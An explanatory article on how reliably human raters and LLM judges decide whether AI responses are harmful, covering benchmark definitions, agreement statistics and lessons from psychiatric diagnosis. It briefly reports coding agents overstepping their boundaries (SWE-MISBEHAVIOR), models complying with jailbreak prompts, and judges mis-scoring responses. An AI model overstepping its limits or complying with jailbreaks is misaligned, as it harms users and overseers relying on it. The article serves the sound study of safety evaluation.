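# How Reliable Are Human and Model Judgments of Whether an AI Response Is Harmful?

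## What is decided when a response is called harmful

A harm judgment is a decision about whether an AI response is harmful, recorded as a yes/no label or a score. The people who make these judgments are called raters, and they include clinicians, crowdworkers and sometimes ordinary users. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that grades another model's responses, either by following written instructions or after being trained for the task.

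AI companies use harm judgments at several points, including in training and in screening live traffic. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which a grading model scores each draft answer from 0 to 1 for safety and again for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a draft with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. To screen live traffic, Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation right after replying and assign it a priority score for human review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced this technique as an extra layer of misuse detection.

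The most public use of these judgments is in safety benchmarks, fixed sets of prompts on which testers compare models. The results help a company decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. Anthropic concedes in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

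### From one response to a score

In a mild, invented case, a man tells a chatbot that his heart has been racing on and off all week. His doctor ran tests last month, found nothing and put it down to anxiety. He asks whether he should go back. The chatbot replies that this does sound like anxiety, that clear tests are a good sign and that he probably doesn't need another appointment. It says that slow breathing and less coffee may help, and that he should see a doctor if he feels faint or the racing gets worse. It adds that a chatbot is no substitute for a doctor.

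Three raters read the exchange carefully. Their rubric, the written rules and scale for their judgments, has a single rule, which is to mark a response harmful if it could contribute to physical or psychological harm. One rater marks the reply harmless because it names the warning signs and is roughly what a sensible friend would say. Another marks it harmful because a chatbot that cannot take a pulse has talked a man out of an appointment. The third also marks it harmful, but for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks he looks like someone who repeatedly seeks reassurance, and that a soothing answer tonight will bring him back tomorrow with the same question.

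The testers now combine the labels by majority vote. The reply is counted as harmful, two to one, and the testers usually discard the dissenting label and the reasons behind all three. If an LLM judge reads the same exchange and returns "harmless", the testers count that as the judge's mistake. They repeat the procedure over thousands of prompts and publish the share of harmful responses as the chatbot's score.

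*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. It has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for the official test, spread evenly over 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, hate and specialized advice. Human annotators label a small number of responses under a written standard. An ensemble of language models, some of them fine-tuned for the purpose, labels the rest, and software converts the violations into one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. On HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, two LLM judges rate each response on a five-point rubric, and the published score is an average over judges, then prompts, then five datasets.

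A rubric can remove a disagreement between raters even when the person and the reply stay the same. Under the AILuminate standard, health advice passes as long as it comes with a disclaimer, and annotators are instructed not to check whether the advice is accurate. All three raters would therefore have to pass the reply to the man with the racing heart. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that their hazard taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm."

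### Three things "harmful" can mean

When a rater or judge marks a response harmful, the label may mean that the model complied with a bad request, that the response contains usable dangerous content, or that it is likely to hurt this particular user.

Compliance is the easiest to score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, so a model cannot score well by refusing everything. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference on the ground that the correct response there is a matter of judgment. This is a reasonable way to set a baseline, but it removes most of the cases on which raters would disagree.

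OpenAI has moved from judging whether a response complies with a bad request toward judging whether its content is dangerous. Under its older policy on illicit behavior, the judgment depended on whether the user seemed to want advice for wrongdoing. Under the newer one, it depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, which Yuan and colleagues call "meaningful facilitation." They illustrate the reason for the change with two prompts that request the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, one worded as a dry engineering problem and the other more bluntly. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the dry one in full and refused the blunt one. Because pyrotechnics have lawful uses, a rater who looks only for compliance with a bad request could pass o3's answer, while a rater who looks for dangerous content would have to flag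 it.

A response can harm the user even when the request is innocent and the response contains no dangerous instructions. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks for the right dose of a drug, where a wrong answer could do damage. Whether a response is harmful may also depend on who receives it. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this with health and finance questions in *Safe for Whom?*. They had professionals write profiles of clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked an LLM judge to rate each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for the person in the profile. The same answers averaged 5 out of 7 ("safe") for the generic user but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. The size of that drop is uncertain because nobody formally checked the judge's ratings against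 those of human experts, but ratings fell for all three models and in both domains.

The reply about the racing heart is harmless as compliance, since the man asked for nothing improper, and harmless as content. Whether it is harmful to him depends on facts about him that the three raters had to guess. The opposite combination is common in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) checked the individual steps of supposedly successful answers against web sources and reclassified many of the answers as invalid, because the model had complied by giving fluent instructions that would not work. Nasty wording is not a guide to harm either. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a response can contain toxic language without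 answering the request, and that a dangerous answer can be polite.

### The definitions written into existing judges

An LLM judge applies whatever definition of harm its instructions contain, and these definitions differ. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) collects several. One judge's instructions call for content free from racism, toxicity and illegality, and add that a safe assistant should "promote positivity". Another's reserve the top mark for a response that fulfills a policy-violating instruction without deviation. A judge with a ten-point scale has to weigh clarity, detail and accuracy. The instructions for JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, require specific harmful details before a response counts as unsafe, and explicitly classify an answer that opens with "Sure" and then delivers nothing as safe. These criteria mix compliance, content and writing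 quality, and none of them concerns the person who asked.

Yang and colleagues define a response as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. They built a test of more than 3,500 prompt–response pairs around this definition. Each harmful prompt comes with four responses that meet all three criteria and eight that fail at least one, such as refusals, warnings, answers to a different question, repetitions of the prompt and empty promises of help. A judge earns half credit for a prompt if it scores every harmful response above the safe ones, and full credit if it also scores them above the irrelevant and useless ones.

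The best existing method, a version of ROUGE, scored 0.823 out of 1. ROUGE is an old measure that counts the words a text shares with a reference text. The best prompted LLM judge scored 0.750. ROUGE had some advantage because it had a sample harmful answer to compare against for every prompt. But the LLM judges also tended to rate responses as harmful when they promised harmful content without providing it. JailbreakBench's judge gave such responses an average of 0.961, where 1 means harmful, despite being explicitly instructed to treat them as harmless. It scored something closer to compliance than to the harmful content its instructions described. When the request was for ways to steal a neighbor's puppy, a single sentence announcing a step-by-step guide, with no guide after it, scored 1.000, while a response that described actual methods scored 0.667.

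But a low score on this test does not always mean the judge failed. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, always ranked the harmful responses above the plain refusals, yet it scored 0.484, largely because it also flagged irrelevant and useless text. Many of those flags would be correct under a definition of harm that covers unsafe talk of any kind.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, show how far apart the definitions can pull a result. They took five benchmarks, all of which derive their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. They generated one set of responses from 13 open models and ran every benchmark's scorer on the same text. For the prompts of a benchmark named ForbiddenQuestions, the scorers returned these figures:

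| Scorer | What makes a response unsafe | Share marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It provides some level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It does not refuse, and is specific and convincing | about 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It complies to a high degree against policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

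Definitions are probably only part of the explanation. The scorers also use different judge models, and ForbiddenQuestions uses a small, old one, ChatGLM2-6B. The design does not separate the effect of the wording from that of the judge model.

### Reliability, validity and kinds of error

Reliability is consistency, whether between different raters judging the same reply (inter-rater reliability) or between repeated assessments (test-retest reliability). Validity is whether the judgment measures the harm it is meant to measure. The disclaimer rule shows the difference, because three raters who apply it to the racing-heart reply will agree perfectly, but their agreement will be no evidence about whether the man is better or worse off. Under the looser rubric, two raters agreed that the reply was harmful but had different harms in mind.

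The same gap can exist in a whole benchmark. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts in HELM Safety, measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. If it did, one underlying scale should predict well which of the 81 models pass which prompts. That scale predicted the results clearly worse than separate scales for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. Two chatbots with equal HarmBench scores may therefore differ a good deal in what they refuse, and even perfectly consistent judges would not have revealed this.

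Most of the remaining terms depend on a reference label, the label that testers treat as correct when they score another rater or model. For the man's reply, the reference label was the majority verdict of three raters. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues used the majority rating of experts, and their LLM judge matched it in 83.3% of the cases reviewed. Sometimes the reference label comes from a model. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's self-assessments catch 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure how well the two models agree.

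Suppose testers collect 1,000 replies to worried users like this man, and the panel marks 100 of them harmful. The base rate, the share of harmful replies in the set, is 10%. An LLM judge flags 80 of those 100, so its sensitivity is 80%. It passes 810 of the 900 harmless replies, so its specificity is 90%. It flags 170 replies in total, and the panel marked only 80 of those harmful, so its precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, is 47%. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were harmful, a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 8 harmful replies and 99 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to about 7%.

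Mu reports on a set of 330 jailbreak responses, 73 of them successes according to the human labels. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with those labels 85.5% of the time, but marking every response a failure would have achieved 78% agreement. The judge's precision was 64.7%, so roughly 30 of its 85 flags were wrong by the human labels. Such false positives raise the success rate that a study reports for an attack. Mu writes of "agreement" rather than correctness because the human labels may contain errors too.

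### Why no laboratory test settles it

Some parts of a harm judgment have factual answers. Testers can find out whether a damaging claim about a living person is false, or whether a step in a procedure is correct. But Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that harmfulness cannot be observed directly in a model's output, and that in many cases there is no objective label to appeal to.

For the man with the racing heart, the direct test would be to compare what he does after reading the reply with what he would have done after reading a different one, but nobody can observe both. Researchers could randomize replies across many such users and follow them for months, but that would give an average effect and not show whether this reply harmed this man. For dangerous instructions, nobody should run the decisive experiment. The usual format of benchmarks limits the evidence further. *How Should AI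 Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the benchmarks in its survey rely on isolated single-turn exchanges, whereas the harm that worried the last rater would build up over weeks of asking the same question.

Raters would still disagree to some extent even if they knew all the consequences. If the reply spares fifty people a pointless appointment but delays one for someone who needed it, raters still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. In practice, the main way to check a harm judgment is to compare it with another. Psychiatrists have long been in a similar position. They have no blood test or scan for most of their diagnoses, and since the 1950s they have run trials to measure how often two clinicians reach the same diagnosis.

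## How agreement is calculated, and how the figures mislead

The obvious way to report such a trial is to give the percentage of cases on which the two clinicians agree, and many studies of harm judgments report the same kind of figure. It is easy to understand, but some of the agreement may be due to chance. If two raters each mark 5% of responses harmful at random, they will agree on about 90% of the responses, nearly always because both marked them safe.

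Statisticians try to subtract the agreement expected by chance, but they disagree on how much that is. So the same labels can show excellent agreement under one formula and agreement close to chance under another.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the most widely used correction in 1960. For two raters, his kappa is

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, the share of responses that both raters labeled the same way. Pe is the agreement they would reach if each kept their usual rate of "harmful" labels but assigned labels at random. The numerator is how far their agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often than that.

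Suppose two raters label 1,000 responses from a jailbreak test, where about half are harmful, and 1,000 from everyday conversations, where few are. They agree on 900 responses in each set.

| | Balanced set | Rare-harm set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 450 | 25 |
| Both say safe | 450 | 875 |
| Only rater A says harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Only rater B says harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Observed agreement (Po) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
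| Chance agreement (Pe) | 0.50 | 0.861 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.28 |

In the balanced set, each rater marks 500 responses harmful. Random labels would match on "harmful" a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and on "safe" another quarter, so Pe is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In the rare-harm set, each rater marks only 75 responses harmful. Random labels would then match 0.075² + 0.925² = 86.1% of the time, mostly on "safe". The raters' agreement is about 4 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 14, so kappa is 0.28.

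### Why rare harms lower kappa

Many researchers regard this fall in kappa as a defect, and Gwet (2008) gives the mathematical case in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Suppose every response has a correct label, both raters are as good at recognizing harmful responses as harmless ones, and they make their mistakes independently. Their raw agreement then depends only on their skill, but their kappa also depends on the share of responses that are harmful. Kappa is highest when that share is half and falls to zero as it approaches 0% or 100%.

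Both sets of 1,000 fit this description. Two raters who are each right 94.7% of the time would produce the balanced set if half the responses were harmful, and the rare-harm set if about 2.5% were. The raters are equally accurate in both, so it seems wrong to call their agreement good in one and poor in the other.

But the labels are worse in the rare-harm set, because precision falls as harm becomes rarer, even when the raters' skill stays the same. Roughly two thirds of each rater's flags there are mistakes, and when one rater marks a response harmful, the other agrees only one time in three. A kappa of 0.28 is a misleading measure of the raters' skill, but it correctly indicates that their labels are unreliable for finding harmful responses.

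The same goes for Gwet's own example, in which two raters sort 125 people into two categories. They agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that uses the raters' average rates, is −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive. However, one rater put two people in the rarer category, and the other put five different people there. The raters may well be competent, but these data contain no evidence that they can recognize the rarer category.

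Kappa can be high even when the base rate is low. *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement* (Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern, 1996) compared diagnoses of drug dependence in 370 substance users under the third and fourth editions of the American psychiatric manual. Among people with at least one symptom of opiate dependence, about 70% met the criteria for the diagnosis and kappa was 0.73. In the whole sample, only about 17% met the criteria and kappa was 0.90. The whole sample included many people who were plainly not dependent on opiates, and the two editions gave the same result for nearly all of them.

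Adding easy cases to a benchmark has the same effect. If testers add 9,000 recipe requests with obviously harmless answers to the balanced set, and both raters pass them all, raw agreement rises from 90% to 99% and kappa from 0.80 to 0.89, even though the raters are no better at the hard cases. Langenbucher and colleagues warn that two diagnostic systems may agree on the many people who clearly aren't ill, disagree about which few are, and still show good agreement overall. They nonetheless recommend kappa as the default, because the alternatives they tested were just as sensitive to the base rate.

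Uebersax (1987) raises a deeper objection to kappa in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*. Kappa's chance term is the agreement expected if all the raters were guessing. A kappa above zero indicates that they are not, but its size has no obvious meaning. In one of Uebersax's models, two diagnosticians who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 80% reach a kappa of 0.36 when half the patients are ill and 0.17 when a tenth are. In another model, diagnosticians recognize clear cases with certainty and guess only on the rest, and kappa is much higher for the same sensitivity and specificity. Researchers therefore cannot infer raters' skill from kappa unless they know how the raters decide, which they rarely do.

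### Gwet's AC1 and agreement on each label

Gwet's solution is a different chance term. He assumes that raters guess only on some items, and that a guess is a coin toss, so the raters agree on half the items where guessing is involved. He estimates how much guessing there is from how evenly the labels divide. If π is the share of "harmful" labels, averaged over the two raters, his estimate is 4π(1 − π), and half of that is the chance agreement:

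AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe = 2π(1 − π)

In the balanced set, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. In the rare-harm set, π is 0.075, Pe is 0.139, and AC1 is 0.88. With raw agreement fixed at 90%, AC1 rises as harmful responses become rarer.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how plausible the model of guessing is. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the common criticism that Cohen's "always guess" model is unrealistic, and it surely is for trained raters who read each response. But AC1 can be high even when raters do nothing but guess. Two raters who each flag 7.5% of responses at random will agree 86% of the time. Their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is 0.84, and the rare-harm set's 0.88 is hardly better. This happens because Gwet's formula assumes that less guessing took place when the split of labels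 is more lopsided. The same assumption would inflate AC1 for an inattentive rater or an LLM judge that labels almost every response "safe".

A recent benchmark shows how much the choice of statistic matters. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests whether language models' advice displaces the user's goal, with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2 as judges. Kappa on the four-level scale was 0.593. The paper attributes this partly to skewed labels and switches to AC1 for the yes/no outcome, reporting a value of 0.718 and calling the agreement "substantial". GPT-4.1 found displacement in 30.9% of cases and Kimi-K2 in 20.4%. These rates and the AC1 imply that the judges agreed on about 83% of cases, that kappa on the yes/no outcome was about 0.55, and that Kimi-K2 flagged only about 55% of the cases GPT-4.1 flagged. Judges labeling at random at the same two rates would have had an AC1 of about 0.37. The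 skew is also fairly mild, and a good part of the disagreement comes from one judge being stricter than the other, which AC1 does not remove.

The word "substantial" comes from a scale devised for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying that scale to AC1, because the two statistics are not comparable.

A simpler solution is to report agreement separately for each label. Positive agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of responses both raters call harmful, and b and c are the numbers of each kind of disagreement. Negative agreement uses the same formula but replaces a with the number of responses both call safe. In the balanced set, both figures are 0.90. In the rare-harm set, negative agreement is 0.95 but positive agreement is only 0.33, which shows that the raters often disagree about which responses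 are harmful. Adding 9,000 recipe requests would not change positive agreement, because the formula leaves out responses that both raters call safe.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which two veterinary ophthalmologists checked the left eyes of 60 dogs for an abnormality that would rule out breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but 52 of those were passes, and kappa was 0.18. Agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on failures. When the researchers changed the 53 agreements to 27 passes and 26 failures and kept the seven disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77. They also calculated an adjusted kappa that ignores the base rate, 2Po − 1, which only rescales raw agreement (Po) and is therefore 0.77 for both versions. They recommend using such figures to help interpret kappa,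 not to replace it.

Separate figures would also help in studies where kappa falls to about zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their boundaries, Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. The paper correctly explains that these two types are so rare that a few disagreements can push kappa below zero. But when violations are this rare, a negative kappa usually also means that the judge and the humans flagged almost none of the same cases, so high raw agreement is no evidence that the judge can find such violations.

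### Two published validations

Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) built *MHSafeEval* to test chatbots that act as mental health counselors. A language model plays a vulnerable client and tries to get harmful replies from the counselor over up to ten turns. The LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores severity from 1 to 5, and scores of 2 or higher count as harmful. To check the judge, two experts gave yes/no verdicts on 100 dialogues without seeing its scores. Lee and colleagues left out the neutral verdicts and compared the judge with each expert and with a combined label, which was "harmful" only if both experts judged the dialogue harmful.

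Lee and colleagues report agreement of 77.9% to 86.8% and kappas of 0.33 to 0.39. They call the agreement strong in the body of the paper, but their appendix also gives the standard label for such kappas, "fair". Readers can calculate the counts from the reported percentages.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert both say harmful | 75 | 63 |
| Only the judge says harmful | 5 | 14 |
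| Only the expert says harmful | 7 | 4 |
| Judge and expert both say safe | 4 | 9 |
| Agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Both experts labeled most of the dialogues harmful. Expert A labeled only nine safe, and the judge labeled four of those nine safe. A judge that marked every dialogue harmful would have agreed with expert A 90% of the time, more often than the real judge did. It would have agreed with expert B 74% of the time, less often than the real judge did. The real judge's raw agreement was lower with B than with A, but its kappa was higher because B's labels were more evenly split between harmful and safe.

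The judge's sensitivity is good, as it flags 91.5% to 95.2% of the dialogues the experts labeled harmful. Its specificity is much lower, at 44% by expert A's labels and 39% by expert B's. These specificity estimates could be well off because they rest on only 9 and 23 safe dialogues, but mistaking safe dialogues for harmful ones would inflate the benchmark's attack success rates, which run from 91.4% to 99.7% across eight models.

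Lee and colleagues also had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge every counselor turn again to check whether GPT-4o-mini treats chatbots from its own company differently. They found no sign that it does, but the two judges agreed on only 41% to 62% of the turns, depending on the chatbot. The researchers attributed the remaining disagreement to real differences in how the chatbots behave. Such differences might explain why agreement varies between chatbots, but not why two judges reach different verdicts on the same turn. The researchers also tested these figures against 50%, which is the chance level only if at least one judge calls half the turns harmful.

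*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of raw and corrected figures, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges. The judges compared pairs of answers for general quality or correctness, not harm, but the statistical problem is the same. On MT-Bench, where people pick the better of two chatbot answers or declare a tie, the judges matched the human label 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between the two figures ranged from 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points across judges. It averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong, and about 10 on RewardBench.

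Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third for MT-Bench's three labels. But with chance agreement at one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.775, far above any value they reported. The handling of ties probably explains much of the difference. Their exact-match figure excludes comparisons that the human called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them. If humans call a fifth of the comparisons ties and the judge never does, a judge that agrees with humans on 85% of the rest agrees with them on 68% of all comparisons. Chance agreement is then 40%, and kappa is 0.47, close to the reported values.

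RewardBench has two balanced labels and no ties, so it shows the effect of the chance correction more clearly. Kappa is then about 2Po − 1, where Po is the observed agreement, so GPT-4.1's 90.6% agreement should become about 0.81. The reported kappa is 0.809. The correction alone therefore lowers a good judge's score by about ten points on a balanced yes/no task. The gap on MT-Bench is much larger, which shows that a headline figure of "85% agreement" can hide a lot, including which items the researchers left out of the count.

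*Rating Roulette* (2025) found that human raters on MT-Bench agreed with one another 82.7% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.478. A kappa near 0.5 on this benchmark is therefore not necessarily the judges' fault.

The ranking of judges also depended on the task. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. And a judge can be consistent for a bad reason. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but when each pair appeared in both orders, it favored the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

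### Krippendorff's alpha and lenient raters

Kappa works for two raters who label everything. Harm datasets often have dozens of raters, each of whom sees only some of the responses, and for these researchers tend to use Krippendorff's alpha. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same response. De is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings, regardless of rater or response. For yes/no labels, a disagreement counts as 1. For scores on a scale, researchers commonly use the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. A response needs only two ratings to be included.

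Because alpha pools the ratings, it can be much lower than kappa when one rater consistently scores higher than the other. Suppose one rater gives all of 100 responses a 4 for harm and another gives them all a 2. The squared difference on every response is 4, so Do is 4. The pool contains 100 fours and 100 twos, so two ratings drawn from it have a squared difference of 4 about half the time, and De is about 2. Alpha is therefore about 1 − 4/2, or −1. Kappa is 0, because the raters never agree and labels drawn at random from each rater's own ratings would never agree either.

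These data show only a leniency difference, a steady gap in how harshly the two raters score. Neither rater has distinguished any response from any other, so they do not have opposite views of harm, even though alpha is near −1. If their views were opposite, one rater might give 4 to half the responses and 2 to the rest, while the other did the reverse. Alpha would again be close to −1, but kappa would now be −1 as well.

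Alpha can be negative even when two raters rank every response in the same order. Suppose one rater spreads the scores 1, 2 and 3 evenly over 300 responses and another scores each response exactly two points higher. Their scores correlate perfectly, yet alpha is −0.20. How much this gap matters depends on how the scores are used. If testers count every score of 3 or more as harmful, one rater flags a third of the responses and the other flags all of them. If testers only want to know which of two chatbots is worse, and both raters score both chatbots, the gap cancels out. It makes sense to compare raters' average scores before concluding from a negative alpha that they see harm in opposite ways.

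*Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) adds partial credit to kappa. The coefficient is one minus the ratio of weighted observed disagreement to weighted chance disagreement, with chance calculated from each rater's own rates, as in the original kappa. Researchers usually choose squared weights, which suit a scale on which every step matters about equally, but harm scores are often converted to yes/no labels. In MHSafeEval, the step from 1 to 2 separates safe from harmful, yet with squared weights it counts as the smallest possible disagreement.

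### Intraclass correlations and the number of raters

For scores, many clinical researchers prefer the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variation in scores into three parts: real differences between responses, leniency differences between raters, and everything else, such as a rater's unusual reaction to one particular reply. The version called ICC(2,1) is for studies in which the same raters, drawn from a larger population, score every response:

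ICC(2,1) = V(responses) / [V(responses) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

V stands for variance. If the three variances are 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, the ICC is 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.30, so 30% of the variation in a single rater's scores reflects differences between responses.

ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k raters. Averaging divides the two unwanted variances by k, and with three raters the result is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.4/3) = 0.56. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer directly from the single-rater reliability R:

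R(k) = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

If the ICC for a single rater is 0.30, the ICC for the average of three raters' scores is 0.56. With nine raters it is 0.79, and with ten it passes 0.80. A paper that reports an ICC of 0.56 and one that reports 0.30 may therefore have equally reliable raters. Often, three people score a small sample for validation and one person scores everything else, in which case the single-rater figure is the right one.

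The formula also assumes that raters make independent errors. If all ten raters wrongly believe that a chatbot should never discuss a racing heart, averaging their scores will not reduce the resulting error. The same problem affects panels of LLM judges that share training data or tendencies. A shared error can also raise the ICC, because it makes the raters' scores more alike.

### How the choice of responses moves the figure

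The numerator of the ICC is the real variance between responses, so the ICC falls when the responses resemble one another. Suppose the two unwanted variances add up to 0.5, an error of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. On a benchmark that mixes crude bomb-making instructions with cake recipes, the variance between responses might be 2.0, which gives an ICC of 0.80. On a set of borderline medical answers, that variance might be only 0.2, and the same raters making errors of the same size would have an ICC of 0.29. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and the drop in kappa for rare harms is closely related. Researchers who study only hard cases can therefore report worse agreement than those who include easy ones, even if their raters are better.

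Combining several questions can have the opposite effect. A rubric might have two dimensions, dangerous instructions and lack of empathy, each scored from 1 to 5. The chatbot rarely gives dangerous instructions, so two raters each score that dimension 1 or 2 at random. It is always rather cold, so they score lack of empathy 4 or 5, also at random. Alpha is 0 within each dimension, but 0.90 if the researchers put all the scores into one calculation.

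The arithmetic is correct, because two scores for the same response and dimension differ by at most one point, while scores drawn from the whole pool often differ by three or four. But the raters agree only that this chatbot is colder than it is dangerous, and have no shared view of which responses are worse on either dimension. Combining responses from a very safe and a very unsafe chatbot can inflate agreement in the same way. The remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each dimension, and for each type of response if the types differ a lot.

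### The cut-off scales

Most papers also describe their agreement figure with a word. The three scales they use most come from Landis and Koch (1977), who wrote theirs for kappa; Cicchetti (1994), whose scale researchers usually cite for ICCs; and Krippendorff (1980), who worked on coding texts.

| Landis and Koch | Cicchetti | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below: poor | below 0.40: poor | below 0.67: discount the conclusions |
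| up to 0.20: slight | 0.40–0.59: fair | 0.67–0.80: tentative conclusions |
| 0.21–0.40: fair | 0.60–0.74: good | above 0.80: definite conclusions |
| 0.41–0.60: moderate | 0.75 and above: excellent | |
| 0.61–0.80: substantial | | |
| 0.81 and above: almost perfect | | |

Landis and Koch call a value of 0.70 "substantial" and Cicchetti calls it "good", but Krippendorff considers it enough for only tentative conclusions. MHSafeEval's kappas are "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Cicchetti's. None of the scales accounts for the base rate, the range of the responses or the number of raters averaged, though each can move a figure across several bands.

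The boundaries are conventions. Landis and Koch acknowledged that theirs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out. Krippendorff accepted that the right threshold depends on the method and the research question. A kappa of 0.5 may be good enough for comparing two chatbots over thousands of responses, where random errors largely average out, but much too low for deciding whether one worried user received a dangerous answer. Psychiatrists have argued over how much agreement to require for their own diagnoses.

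## What psychiatry learned from testing its diagnoses

That argument has lasted half a century, partly because the trials on either side measured different things. In some trials, two clinicians judged the same interview. In others, each clinician interviewed the patient separately or read a written case. Published kappas for schizophrenia range from 0.46 to 0.81, and readers can't tell which result is better without knowing how the researchers collected the diagnoses.

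### The first trials

In the first part of *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), the psychiatrist Aaron Beck reviewed the existing studies of diagnostic agreement and judged them all inconclusive because their methods were flawed. He wanted researchers to systematically vary the likely causes of disagreement: the psychiatrists' experience, the time between interviews, the use of outside information and how finely the diagnostic categories were divided. Trials since then have differed in all four, but rarely in just one at a time.

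In the second part of *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists independently examine 153 patients. The two doctors chose the same specific diagnosis for 54% of the patients. When both said they were certain, they agreed 81% of the time. Each doctor could also name an alternative diagnosis, and with these included, the two had at least one diagnosis in common in 82% of cases. Beck's team took this as a sign that the doctors agreed more than their first choices suggested. They may be right, but including alternatives gives each pair up to four chances to match.

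The doctors also rated the depth of each patient's depression on a four-point scale, and their ratings were within one point of each other 99% of the time. That standard is easy to meet, because two doctors picking points at random would meet it 62.5% of the time, and two who used only the middle two points would always meet it. The result about certainty is more useful for harm judgments, because a rater's own doubt is a fair predictor of whether a second rater will disagree, and a yes/no label alone doesn't record that doubt.

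American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. The US–UK Diagnostic Project investigated whether the patients or the doctors differed. As Surís, Holliday and North (2016) recount in *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, the researchers used semi-structured interviews, rated videotapes and reviewed case records. They traced the gap to how New York and London hospitals made diagnoses. London psychiatrists would have diagnosed manic-depressive illness in many patients who were diagnosed with schizophrenia in New York.

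Two New York psychiatrists might well have agreed about such a patient, and a trial held only in New York would have counted their agreement as good reliability. Harm raters recruited from one company or country could similarly share a habit of judgment, and measuring agreement within the group would not reveal it.

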